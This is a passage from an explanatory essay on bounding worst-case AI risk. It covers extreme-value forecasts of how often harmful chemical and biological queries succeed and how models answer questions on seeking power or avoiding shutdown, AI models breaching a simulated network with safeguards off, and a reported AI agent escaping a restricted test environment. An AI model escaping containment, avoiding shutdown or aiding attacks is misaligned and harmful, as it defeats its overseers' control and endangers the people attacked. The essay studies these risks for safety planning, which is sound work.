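Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

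The extreme value forecasts of p for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme value forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

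The researchers also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of instructions. Here the forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.05 on average. But a model's answers to these questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The results are useful, but a factor of 50 is a large error for anyone deciding whether a release is safe. The researchers could check forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and no one has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

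The forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers change their approach after a refusal or when people find new uses for a model. A new model would need new measurements, much as a warmer climate makes old rainfall statistics less reliable. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecast while the model is deployed.

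Developers can search for the query that makes a model behave worst. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a query so unusual that nobody would send it, and miss others that people would send. Dam engineers face a similar choice between modeling the most severe storm they can and estimating how often severe storms occur.

### Insurance limits

An insurance contract states the most the insurer will pay, so that maximum is known exactly. The insurer can use the limit to work out how much money it needs to hold, but the limit doesn't reduce the damage.

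Some insurers prefer not to cover claims involving generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions that insurers can add to a business's general liability policy.

Nuclear power has a more elaborate arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American nuclear plant must currently carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Their liability stops there, and Congress would have to decide how to cover the rest. Japan does not cap its operators' liability, and the operator of the Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen, or over $60 billion, in compensation for the 2011 accident.

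The American cap on nuclear liability at least guarantees victims some money, because the law requires reactor owners to provide it. An insurance exclusion for AI removes coverage without requiring anyone else to replace it.

A cap on liability can also weaken the incentive to prevent an accident. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss and could halve that chance by spending $200 million. The expected benefit to society is $500 million, so the money is worth spending. If the law caps the developer's liability at $10 billion, the developer's expected saving is only $50 million, and a company that considers only its own costs will not spend the money.

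### AI's record of passing ceilings

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that two models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Its staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and unlike earlier ones it had no deliberate weakness for a model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

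The newer of the two models took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test showed. The institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. An inability argument based on Sol's failures would therefore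 have been doubtful for Sol itself, and would have provided no evidence about the next model.

The institute's own projections have also been too low. It measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need to do the computer security tasks that the model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Help Net Security reports in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that newer models have since done better than projected.

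The doubling time of AI ability has a large effect on safety margins. Suppose a harmful task would take an expert three times as long as the longest task a model can complete. Models will reach the harmful task in about 13 months if the length of task they can complete doubles every 8 months, but in about 7 months if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Forecasters have made the same mistake about AI in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

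| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

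These failures are less independent than they look, because one unexpectedly fast trend can exceed many forecasts at once. Forecasts are also different from upper limits, since even a good median forecast should be too low half the time. Test designers usually aim just beyond what current models can do, so we should expect models to beat their tests eventually.

Some predictions of AI progress have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

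Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve any challenges in its top category, "Elite". But the success rate in the category below rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, so it would be unwise to treat the top category as a limit on what models can do.

### Limits that people impose

A speed limit is a rule that drivers can break, and people can set one without knowing a car's top speed, which is a fact that engineers can discover. People can likewise impose a limit on AI without knowing how capable it could become.

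In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

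They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testers can calculate perplexity directly, without finding the prompts that bring out a model's best work. But perplexity can miss gains from reinforcement learning, as it did with the three Claude Sonnet models.

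An imposed limit avoids the problem of proving that a maximum exists, but it works only if people obey it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Companies have a reason to adopt shared rules because one that stops alone may fall behind. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

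### Should we plan for the worst when probabilities are unknown?

Planning for the worst case lets a developer act before anyone can estimate its probability. OpenAI did this while testing the upcoming Astra model. Under its safety framework, a model's cyberattack ability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Early results did not prove that Astra could do this, but OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that level, so it strengthened its testing of safeguards. The Zero Energy results later supported the Critical rating.

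An inability argument sensibly reverses the burden of proof. The developer must show that the model can't cause the harm, and the safeguards stay if the evidence is unclear.

A rough probability is often enough. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss. They are worth the money if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, so a developer who thinks the chance is between 2% and 20% doesn't need a better estimate.

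The difficulty is choosing which worst case to use. If a critic assumes a $10 trillion loss instead, the same safeguards are worth buying at a probability of 1 in 200,000, and a still larger loss would justify almost any expense. The total harm that AI could cause has no useful ceiling, so this reasoning sets no limit on the loss one can assume. Dam regulators use the PMF as their limit largely because they have agreed to do so.

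Planning for the worst can also support opposite decisions. If OpenAI releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws, criminals may use it to attack hospitals. If OpenAI withholds the model, hospitals' security teams may not find the same flaws before someone else does. Either outcome could be disastrous, so the choice depends on which is more likely and how much each safeguard would help. OpenAI has compromised by giving the public a version with stricter safeguards and reserving a more permissive one for approved security specialists, whose use it monitors.
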